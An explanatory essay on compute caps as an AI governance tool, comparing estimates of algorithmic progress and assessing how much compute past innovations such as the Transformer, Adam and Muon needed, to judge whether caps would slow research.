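# Would an international compute cap itself slow algorithmic progress in AI?

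## What a compute cap limits, and why better algorithms wear it down

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that developers may use to build artificial intelligence. Its supporters want governments to be able to slow or halt work on the most capable systems, and computing power depends on physical chips that governments can regulate. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, that a small number of factories make virtually all such chips, and that most of the world's stock sits in relatively few data centres. No international cap exists yet, and every proposal for one faces the problem that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. A limit that holds AI capabilities in place this year will not hold them next year unless governments lower it.

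The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and code using billions of adjustable numbers. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and corrects the numbers slightly after each portion. All of this is arithmetic, and it is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip. Training compute is the total FLOP used in one training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing this total with a rate per second, which is how chip makers quote the speed of their products. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second reach 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report.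 The computation for one such run cost about $500 million.

Models become more capable fairly predictably as training compute increases, and developers have bought a great deal of it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows by a factor of about 5 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a factor of 4.1 for a broader set of notable models. The growth comes from both better chips and bigger budgets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending by about 2.5, which multiply to a little under 4. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *Our latest work* page for November 2026 that spending on compute is still growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, though these totals cover more than training.

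### What each kind of cap restricts

Developers use some of their compute for research. Researchers try ideas on small models, repeat the promising trials at larger sizes, and only then commit to the big run. Experiment compute is the compute used in research runs other than the final training of a released model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds experiment compute and training compute together as R&D compute, and in one calculation takes training to be only a tenth of the total. It therefore matters a good deal which part of the budget a cap applies to.

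A training-run cap limits the FLOP used in any single training run, whether that run is an experiment or the final training of a model. A developer may still run as many experiments within the limit as it can pay for. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory with 10^26 FLOP available could run a hundred experiments at the limit or ten thousand at a hundredth of it. The regulator also has to decide what counts as part of a run. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and analysts usually count only the compute for the smaller model. A run can therefore appear to use little compute even though it depends on another that used much more.

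An R&D compute cap limits the total compute a developer may use for research and training in a period, such as a year. Small experiments, which a training-run cap does not restrict, draw on the same allowance as the final model. Such a cap does not by itself fix the size of the largest model. A developer that normally uses a tenth of its allowance for final training could stop experimenting for a year and train a model with ten times as much compute.

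A hardware cap limits the computing power an actor may own or use, in operations per second or number of chips. It constrains everything the chips do, including serving customers and running AI systems that write research code. But a developer can still do a larger computation by running the chips for longer. The thousand chips in the earlier example reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a regulator would need a separate rule to limit single runs to 10^24 FLOP. If the cap counts chips instead of operations per second, it also loosens whenever a manufacturer releases a faster chip.

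Actual proposals combine these. Barnett describes a regime, built on an earlier draft agreement, that prohibits training above a set threshold, moves all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would undermine the threshold. People could still use existing models. This is a training-run cap with hardware controls to enforce it and research limits to protect it, and it does not limit the total volume of permitted experiments.

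### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better algorithms or better data. Some authors call it software progress because "algorithmic" suggests that data plays no part. Examples include replacing older neural networks with the Transformer, which today's language models use, and filtering poor text out of training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a more recent example, GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

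A standard measure of an algorithmic improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some test score and the new method needs 2 × 10^23, the gain is 3. A developer who adopts the new method and keeps using 6 × 10^23 FLOP gets a model that would have needed 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. The best model that a developer can train under a fixed cap therefore improves as algorithms do.

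The required decline rate is the factor by which governments must cut a cap each year to keep the best permitted model at a fixed capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor g each year, a cap that starts at K must fall to K/g^t after t years. With g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, about 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and about 4 × 10^21 after five. By then, four chips could train a model of that capability in eleven and a half days, which would have taken a thousand chips at the start.

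Governments could lower the cap in response, but a lower cap is harder to enforce, because they can monitor a thousand chips in a data centre far more easily than four chips in an office. Barnett argues that if algorithmic progress continues unabated, control through compute will probably become infeasible at some point, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett also considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. On this view, governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

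### Estimates of the yearly rate

How much all this matters depends on g. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's first announcement of the result, under the same title, gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, while the published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The study is now dated. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, when developers refine the model and, in recent systems, teach it to reason at length before it answers.

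Later estimates are mostly higher. A February 2026 survey of the evidence by Anson Ho of Epoch AI includes a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher that uses the most direct method. For a given level of capability, Scher finds the models that reached it with less and less compute over time and fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of improvement. His median slope is 16 times a year, and his overall guess is 20. Each line has very few models on it, and one implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year.

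Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went about it statistically. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, k the capability that a given increase in log compute buys, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old score with log F lower by Δb/k, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a factor of about 6 a year. The result is very sensitive to k, and they had enough data to estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, the Llama 3.1 family alone 20.

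Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. They divided the time horizon's growth rate by its sensitivity to training compute, then subtracted the growth rate of training compute. They attributed the remainder, about 3.5-fold growth a year, to algorithms.

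Ho's own best guess, counting post-training compute too, is 10 times a year. Epoch AI's topic page *AI software progress* lists no later estimate of the yearly rate. In a newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) of the research centre GovAI pools four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year. That rate is based mainly on the fall in inference compute, the compute for running a finished model, so it is only weak evidence against Ho's figure. Ho estimates the quantity more relevant to a cap on training, but the estimate is a personal judgement, and Ho presents it as one.

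| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range | Where a 10^24 FLOP limit must stand after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 (90% interval) | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80% interval) | 5 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across model families) | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 (95% interval) | 2.9 × 10^23 |
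| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 10^23 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 4 × 10^23 |

The ranges are this wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, especially for post-training, and because models reach top scores on most benchmarks too soon for anyone to follow a long trend. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can bias the estimates in either direction. In a first-pass comparison with controlled experiments, the 2024 study appears to overstate the growth rate about ninefold.

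A ninefold correction would divide the growth rate by nine, turning 2.8 times a year into roughly 1.1, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need to fall only to about 9 × 10^23 in its first year. Whitfill does not insist on the ninefold figure, since the experiments and the 2024 study could differ for many other reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute. Such comparisons imply a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which is evidence against so slow a rate. Overall, the evidence seems to support a gain of several times a year, but gives little reason to prefer any particular number.

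### Progress measured during growth

Forecasters commonly assume that these rates would stay the same if compute were scarce. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies better chips (1.5), larger budgets (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get overall growth of roughly 10 times a year. By that calculation, a cap that froze compute would remove the first two factors and leave the third unchanged. Ho and colleagues make this inference explicit in their 2025 paper, writing that with training compute fixed, algorithmic progress alone could still raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 points for the actual frontier.

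The inference holds only if the third factor is independent of the other two, and the way analysts measure it doesn't show that it is. They usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capabilities that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, as the output growth left over after accounting for inputs. This remainder would be the same whether growth in compute merely coincided with algorithmic progress or contributed to it. Compute growth could contribute by making possible the experiments that lead to new algorithms, or because some innovations help more in larger training runs.

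Other inputs were growing alongside training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total R&D compute rose roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, and Tadepalli cites growth in the company's staff of about 2.3 times a year. The closest thing to an exception is Ho's observation that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This is some evidence that progress can continue through a pause in the growth of training runs. It is little evidence about the effects of a shortage of experiment compute, because the leading developers' total spending on compute was still rising steeply. All the rates in the table come from a period when training compute generally grew 4 to 5 times a year, so they don't show what happens to algorithmic progress when that growth stops.

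## Three views of what a cap would do to algorithmic progress

Predictions about algorithmic progress once compute stops growing therefore rest on argument as much as measurement. Some analysts think a cap would slow progress a great deal. Others expect researchers to keep finding efficiencies with small experiments. A third group agrees that small experiments would suffice for much of the work, and concludes that governments would have to restrict research as well as compute.

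The three views can be compared by the surviving share, s, which is the fraction of the normal rate of algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, that continues under a cap. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability normally falls by a factor of 3 a year. If s is 0.5, it falls under the cap by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, a year. If s is 1, the cap has no effect on algorithmic progress. Most of the people below give no value for s, but their arguments bear on whether it is high or low.

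### A cap slows progress a great deal

Some innovations help mainly in large training runs. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run, and scale-invariant if the gain is the same at every size. Suppose a scale-dependent innovation's gain is proportional to the square root of the run's compute. If developers quadruple the compute per run every year, the gain doubles every year, even without new discoveries. An analyst would record this as rapid algorithmic progress, but it would end as soon as the runs stopped growing.

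*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic gains it can account for between 2012 and 2023 to two scale-dependent changes, meaning changes that help more as compute grows. It raises the possibility that growing compute budgets explain more of the measured progress than the passage of time does. A cap would also make such innovations harder to find. A method that would help greatly at 10^25 FLOP may look mediocre or even harmful at 10^20, and a researcher confined to small runs would probably drop it. The paper concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". This conclusion assumes that the gains come mainly from scale-dependent innovations, and the experiments behind it leave out improvements in data and everything developers have introduced since 2023.

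In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero gives the more recent example of reasoning at length before answering, which would not have worked in any meaningful way in a model the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, however much compute researchers had spent on small experiments. Calero adds that new training methods have to be tested in frontier runs.

Even so, Calero would not rely on a training-run cap, because developers could keep experimenting under it, algorithms would keep improving, and capabilities would jump when governments lifted it. Calero would instead cap the total R&D compute that each company may use in a year, since most algorithmic progress happens in R&D, and would tax companies progressively as they approached the cap. A training-run cap would serve as a backstop. Calero, too, takes final training to be about a tenth of R&D compute, but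 acknowledges that this figure rests largely on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. Company caps might also fail to slow the field if companies kept learning from published research and from one another. In that case, Calero thinks governments would need to cap the field as a whole.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check the disclosures, and shift compute away from research that improves capabilities. They estimate that limiting such research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. An intelligence explosion here is a rapid acceleration in AI progress once AI systems do AI research themselves. In their example of a company's disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute before any reallocation, so the limit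 would cut it by a factor of a little over 4. But a percentage limit allows more compute for this research as the company buys more chips. If total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one after roughly a year, and at threefold growth after about sixteen months. An international cap that fixed the quantity of compute would not allow this growth, so their estimate may be of little use in predicting its effect.

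People who favour limits on R&D compute disagree about how soon the limits would help. Calero expects a benefit only in the medium to long term, but the forum users elifland and romeo value a cap for slowing progress immediately (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). Some of this disagreement may depend on where the cap is set. A cap far below current use would take compute away from researchers at once, while a cap at current use would only stop them from adding more later.

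Calero describes a loop in which revenue attracts investment, which pays for more research. Calero makes this point about taxes on the use of AI, but a cap that delayed better products would presumably weaken the same loop.

A cap would slow capabilities more than algorithms, because it would also stop the growth in training compute. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and better algorithms triple its effect each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without a cap. If half of the algorithmic progress, measured on a log scale, depends on growing hardware, then freezing compute would leave growth of about 1.7-fold a year. On the same scale, that is a little over a fifth of the uncapped pace.

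### Efficiency research continues at small scale

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two prominent open models. Very tight caps would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that American controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

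A count of this kind may overstate the effect of a cap, because the innovations date from years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to use it sparingly. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They would probably also favour innovations that need less compute to develop and that suit smaller systems. Under a hardware cap, they could also run their chips for longer. But the compute used to develop new innovations has been rising every year, and Barnett allows that if this trend continues to 2028, limits 10 to 100 times below the largest training runs of 2025 may begin to slow progress.

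Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ask in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* whether language models would keep improving if the world's computing power froze at its present level. They answer that the models would, through scale-invariant innovations, which they call compute-independent, and they describe hardware controls as "no silver bullet". One of their examples is layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it or a close relative. If small experiments reveal what will work in large models, research becomes cheaper and quicker, and researchers can run many trials in parallel or automate the search. If hardware stops improving, Sanderson and colleagues expect researchers to concentrate on such innovations and to look for versions of the scale-dependent ones that need less computing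 power.

Their leading case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained while the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. This is weaker evidence about an international cap than about export controls. Barnett counts 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed 5, so the company drew heavily on work done elsewhere, some of it in countries with no such restrictions. A worldwide cap would restrict those laboratories too. Sanderson and colleagues also quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on chips and had never been money.

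Sanderson and colleagues concede that the largest gains they identify come from scale-dependent innovations, and they expect hardware controls to moderate the pace of frontier research. They disagree with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* mainly about how much the remaining innovations would add up to. They also point out that laboratories with abundant compute can test more ideas, even when each test is small. A cap on total R&D compute therefore seems likely to slow research that relies on small experiments too, because it would limit how many a laboratory could run. A cap on individual training runs, set well above the size of those experiments, would not limit their number.

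### A cap works only with limits on research

Barnett warns against reading this conclusion about caps alone as proof that algorithmic progress can't be managed, and writes that compute caps probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks. Later in 2025, Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, published a draft treaty based on that principle.

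*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that if only compute were limited, capabilities could still improve through better algorithms. They too expect much research to continue under a cap alone, but they conclude that some of that research should be restricted as well.

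The most familiar concern for Scher and colleagues is gradual algorithmic progress. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, giving the same assurance would require lowering that limit to about 5 chips after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than one before the end of the third. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could, or should want to, monitor ordinary consumer computers once those became dangerous.

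They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If compute needs fell steadily by a factor of three a year, governments could see their limits weakening and respond in time, but a jump as large as the Transformer's might come with little warning. A different approach to AI that needed far less compute than today's methods would be worse still, because its training runs might never come near the thresholds.

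In *The Closing Window*, Barnett allows for much faster progress, up to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within about eight months, which helps explain why Barnett expects a cap without research limits to work for only a few months. Barnett would also restrict work on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many separate clusters. Such work can defeat a treaty that monitors only large clusters, even if it doesn't reduce the compute a model needs.

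Scher and colleagues do not adjust the threefold rate for the effect of their own cap. If caps greatly slow algorithmic progress, the limit on unmonitored chips would last considerably longer than these calculations suggest.

Even a large slowdown in algorithmic progress might not keep a cap effective for long enough. If a cap removed three quarters of that progress, leaving s at 0.25, and the normal rate were 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of only 1.3 in a year, but by a factor of about 240 in twenty years. Larsen and Dean want to gain roughly a year, which they would use to put a more durable arrangement in place. They name two such arrangements, one of which is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's international agreement. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A reader could accept that a cap would cause a large slowdown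 and still think that a halt of that length needs research limits.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Calero thinks that trying to restrict what companies and academics may study would have serious downsides, and prefers to regulate compute. Barnett admits that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might keep inspectors away from classified programmes. Limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

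### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the participants have different caps in mind. Calero would limit the compute for a company's research, as would Larsen and Dean, while Scher and colleagues would limit single training runs and control the chips. The participants would still disagree on eight points if they were all discussing the same cap.

- The compute that innovations need. Barnett's estimates cover the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each innovation. If failed attempts and later tests at large scale used much more, and researchers could not have done without them, a tight cap would have blocked more than half of the innovations.

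- Dependence on scale. A cap costs little if future gains resemble layer normalisation, which helps small and large models alike. It costs much more if they resemble the changes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies, whose benefits grow with the training run.

- Replacing compute with labour. Developers short of chips could hire more researchers, or use AI systems to design experiments more carefully. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is low, extra researchers achieve little without the compute to test their ideas.

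- Replacing large experiments with small ones. The effect of a training-run cap on research depends on how well small trials predict what happens in a large model. Good predictions would let researchers develop methods for runs that nobody was allowed to carry out.

- Data. Neither Sanderson and colleagues nor *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested changes to the training data, so their experiments cannot show whether this part of algorithmic progress would survive a cap.

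- Redirection of effort. Barnett expects scarcity to push researchers towards cheaper innovations. That would offset the cap only if many such innovations are still undiscovered and researchers are neglecting them now because compute is plentiful.

- Funding. Investors may pay for algorithmic research because they expect to profit from larger models, and may withdraw if governments forbid those models. On the other hand, a company that can no longer buy a larger training run might spend the money on researchers.

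- Enforceable limits on research. Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But ideas are easier to hide than data centres, and if governments could not enforce the limits, a treaty that included them would slow algorithmic progress little more than its compute cap would by itself.

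## How much compute past innovations needed

How tight a cap must be to slow research depends partly on how much compute it takes to develop an innovation. Barnett's study of 36 pre-training innovations was the first to measure this across many cases, and it supports the view that efficiency research would continue under a cap. Barnett took the innovations from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models on which those two build, choosing ones that the developers had used over ones that researchers only cite often.

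For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and added these up. The total includes ablations, which are extra runs with one component removed to see what it contributes. Barnett separately recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The published experiments on the Transformer, for example, come to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers ran them on one machine with eight P100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2016. Together, the eight chips had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

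Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Nearly all of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. They give the same answers as the old methods, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model, although they may need hundreds of chips for a short time to measure their speed.

### The catalogue under different caps

Barnett also found that half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts at around 10^21 FLOP. A limit of 8 H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett means the FLOP limit as a budget for a period, say 10^21 FLOP a month, so it is a kind of R&D compute cap. With a monthly budget, some of the blocked innovations would only have been delayed. Six of them took between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, or two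 to six months' allowance. The one that used the most compute would have taken 32 years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has much looser limits on training, and the appendix to Barnett's paper gives enough detail to compare the 36 innovations against them. None of the innovations used more than 10^24 FLOP in total, the level above which the treaty would prohibit a single run. The largest was multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several words or word fragments ahead, with 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP spread over many runs. Twelve innovations used more than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level above which a single run would need approval, but the number with a single run that large may well be smaller. The published experiments for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.5% of one 10^26 FLOP training run.

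The treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities is harder to test, because the source papers report the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Six of those 23 clearly exceeded the limit, and three more used almost exactly 16 H100s. All six are methods for spreading a training run over many chips, which researchers can hardly test without many chips. The largest used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Ten of the twelve innovations above 10^22 FLOP have no hardware figure, so the finding about 8 H100s rests mainly on innovations that used less compute.

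Longer training runs can make up for some of the missing hardware. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 3.85 × 10^23 in about nine months. Real training usually achieves less than half that speed, so it would take more than twice as long. A hardware cap of this size would have greatly slowed the largest projects but would not have made them impossible, except those that studied how to use thousands of chips at once.

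Companies produced 29 of the innovations and academic researchers 7. This split is weak evidence of how much compute matters, because companies also have more researchers working on language models and, as Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work. Twelve of the 29 company innovations, including the Transformer, needed no more than 10^21 FLOP, as did six of the seven academic ones. The seventh, a 2024 method for finishing training on high-quality text, needed 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

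### Deep learning before the catalogue

Several of the ideas these models depend on are older than the Transformer, and their inventors had even less compute. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards and used roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in under ten minutes.

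In 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, an optimiser, the rule that sets how far to adjust each number in a network after each portion of data. They tested it on small networks, some of which recognised handwritten digits. Barnett's catalogue lists AdamW, a later version, at 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, lets a network draw on whichever parts of a text matter most. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation system in 2014 and trained each model in days on a single graphics chip. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft introduced residual networks, which make very deep networks trainable by adding shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. The largest took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

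10^21 FLOP is many times more compute than any of these innovations needed. But they are all famous successes, and the list leaves out anything researchers missed because they lacked compute. The machines they used were also substantial for their time. Researchers may also have first found the ideas that show up in small experiments, leaving those that need more compute for later.

Sometimes an experiment that uses little compute produces a good idea without showing how good it is. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mainly on small models where memory mattered little, and its value became clear only as models grew. Multi-query attention could still have been invented under a tight compute cap, but it might have gone unused.

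### Muon, from speed contests to large models

Muon, a more recent optimiser, suggests that small experiments still produce important methods. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed it in 2024 in public contests to train small networks as quickly as possible. Like Adam, Muon starts from a running average of recent corrections to the network's parameters. Adam then rescales each parameter's correction separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's corrections as a matrix and evens them out so that no single direction of change dominates.

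In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report that their optimizer reduced the record for training a network to classify small photographs with 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. At full speed, the chip performs less than 10^15 FLOP in that time. The optimizer also made the record 1.35 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) until it predicts text to a set standard. All entrants use eight H100s, which is also the hardware cap in Barnett's example.

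The NanoGPT speedrun started from a time of 45 minutes, or at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was about 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, and that many of the later improvements had not appeared anywhere else. In October 2026, Brunborg reduced the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). It is unclear how much of this last gain would carry over to large models, which probably learn such sequences well enough without help.

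Faster training also lets researchers run more experiments with the same compute. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who created the program the contest started from, reported matching GPT-2 in about three hours on eight H100s for $73, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces. Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. OpenAI's 2019 run took a week on 32 Google chips and cost about $43,000. The new run takes about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to a copy of the program's documentation on Mintlify, so a research budget of 10^21 FLOP, enough for roughly one GPT-2 in 2019, would now train 23 models of that quality. Under a fixed cap on R&D compute, algorithmic progress would therefore partly offset the limit on experiments, at least for researchers content to work at a fixed level of capability.

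Developers would not rely on Muon until it had been shown to work on larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and adjusted the size of the updates. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the Moonlight run took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as a 45-minute run in the speedrun. That is more than the treaty would allow without approval, but only a tenth of what it would prohibit.

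The speedrun would have misled Moonshot about weight decay. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, but Moonshot found that without it some parameters grew too large over a long run. There were also doubts about using Muon on still larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that in a run like that of Llama 3 405B, with the software then available, some of Muon's calculations would take about 24 seconds per step, or about nine months over the run's million or so steps.

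Developers evidently found ways round this. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all leading Chinese models, among those trained with Muon, and cites a finding that it needs half as much compute as AdamW. A method from a contest on eight chips became part of frontier training in under two years. Most of the speedrun's tricks have no such record of frontier use, and Gundlach notes in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* that Jordan expects some of them not to work at larger scales. Gundlach estimates the contest's gains since GPT-2 at only about 1.6 times a year, with the training data and model size held fixed. This is slower than most estimates of overall progress, though those include better data and changes that help mainly in large runs.

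### What published experiments leave out

Barnett's catalogue leaves out most later tests at larger scale, and Muon's path from contest to product shows how much it can miss as a result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that researchers who need such tests would also be easier for inspectors to detect. Under a lasting cap on training runs, however, a method would have to work only at the largest permitted size, so nobody would need to know whether it works at 10^26 FLOP.

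Papers also leave out most of the runs that failed, and there can be many. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on a version of the contest where only the optimiser and related settings may change. The agents made about 10,000 runs and reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which could amount to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue have a published compute figure of less than a quarter of that FLOP estimate.

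The agents may have been unusually wasteful. They were good at trying combinations and poor at finding new ideas. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models on the same task, even the best model closed only 81.7% of the gap to the human record. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) puts a complete automated search for better ways to pre-train language models at thousands of chip-hours, including failed attempts. On H100s, that would be roughly 4 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A budget of 10^21 FLOP would be too small for either search, while 10^24 would be enough for twenty or more.

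The catalogue also includes innovations that do not reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. Thirteen of the 36 are mathematically equivalent to the methods they replaced, and let chips do the same arithmetic faster or share it among more machines. These would help a developer under a cap on hardware, but not one under a cap on FLOP. Of the other 23, only 7 fit within 10^21 FLOP.

The table shows how many innovations would fit within each compute budget if the total compute used to develop each one were the published figure, or 10 or 100 times as much. Where the published figure is negligible, the total is assumed to be negligible too.

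| Full cost of each innovation | All 36, budget of 10^21 FLOP | All 36, budget of 10^24 FLOP | The 23 that change the mathematics, 10^21 | The 23 that change the mathematics, 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 18 | 36 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 times as much | 14 | 29 | 5 | 16 |
| 100 times as much | 11 | 24 | 2 | 12 |

Barnett's finding that half of past innovations fit under a compute cap looks fragile for the tighter budget when methods that save no FLOP are excluded. It holds up better for the looser budget of 10^24 FLOP, which would have been enough for 16 of the 23 innovations even if papers report only a tenth of the compute used.

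The count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolating from small experiments, attributes most past gains to two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. The Transformer took little compute to develop, but the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. A GPT-2-sized budget would have allowed the Transformer but not the Chinchilla experiments, at least in the form in which Google DeepMind ran them. A budget of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed both. Weighting innovations by importance therefore makes the effect of a tight cap less certain, but not clearly larger or smaller.

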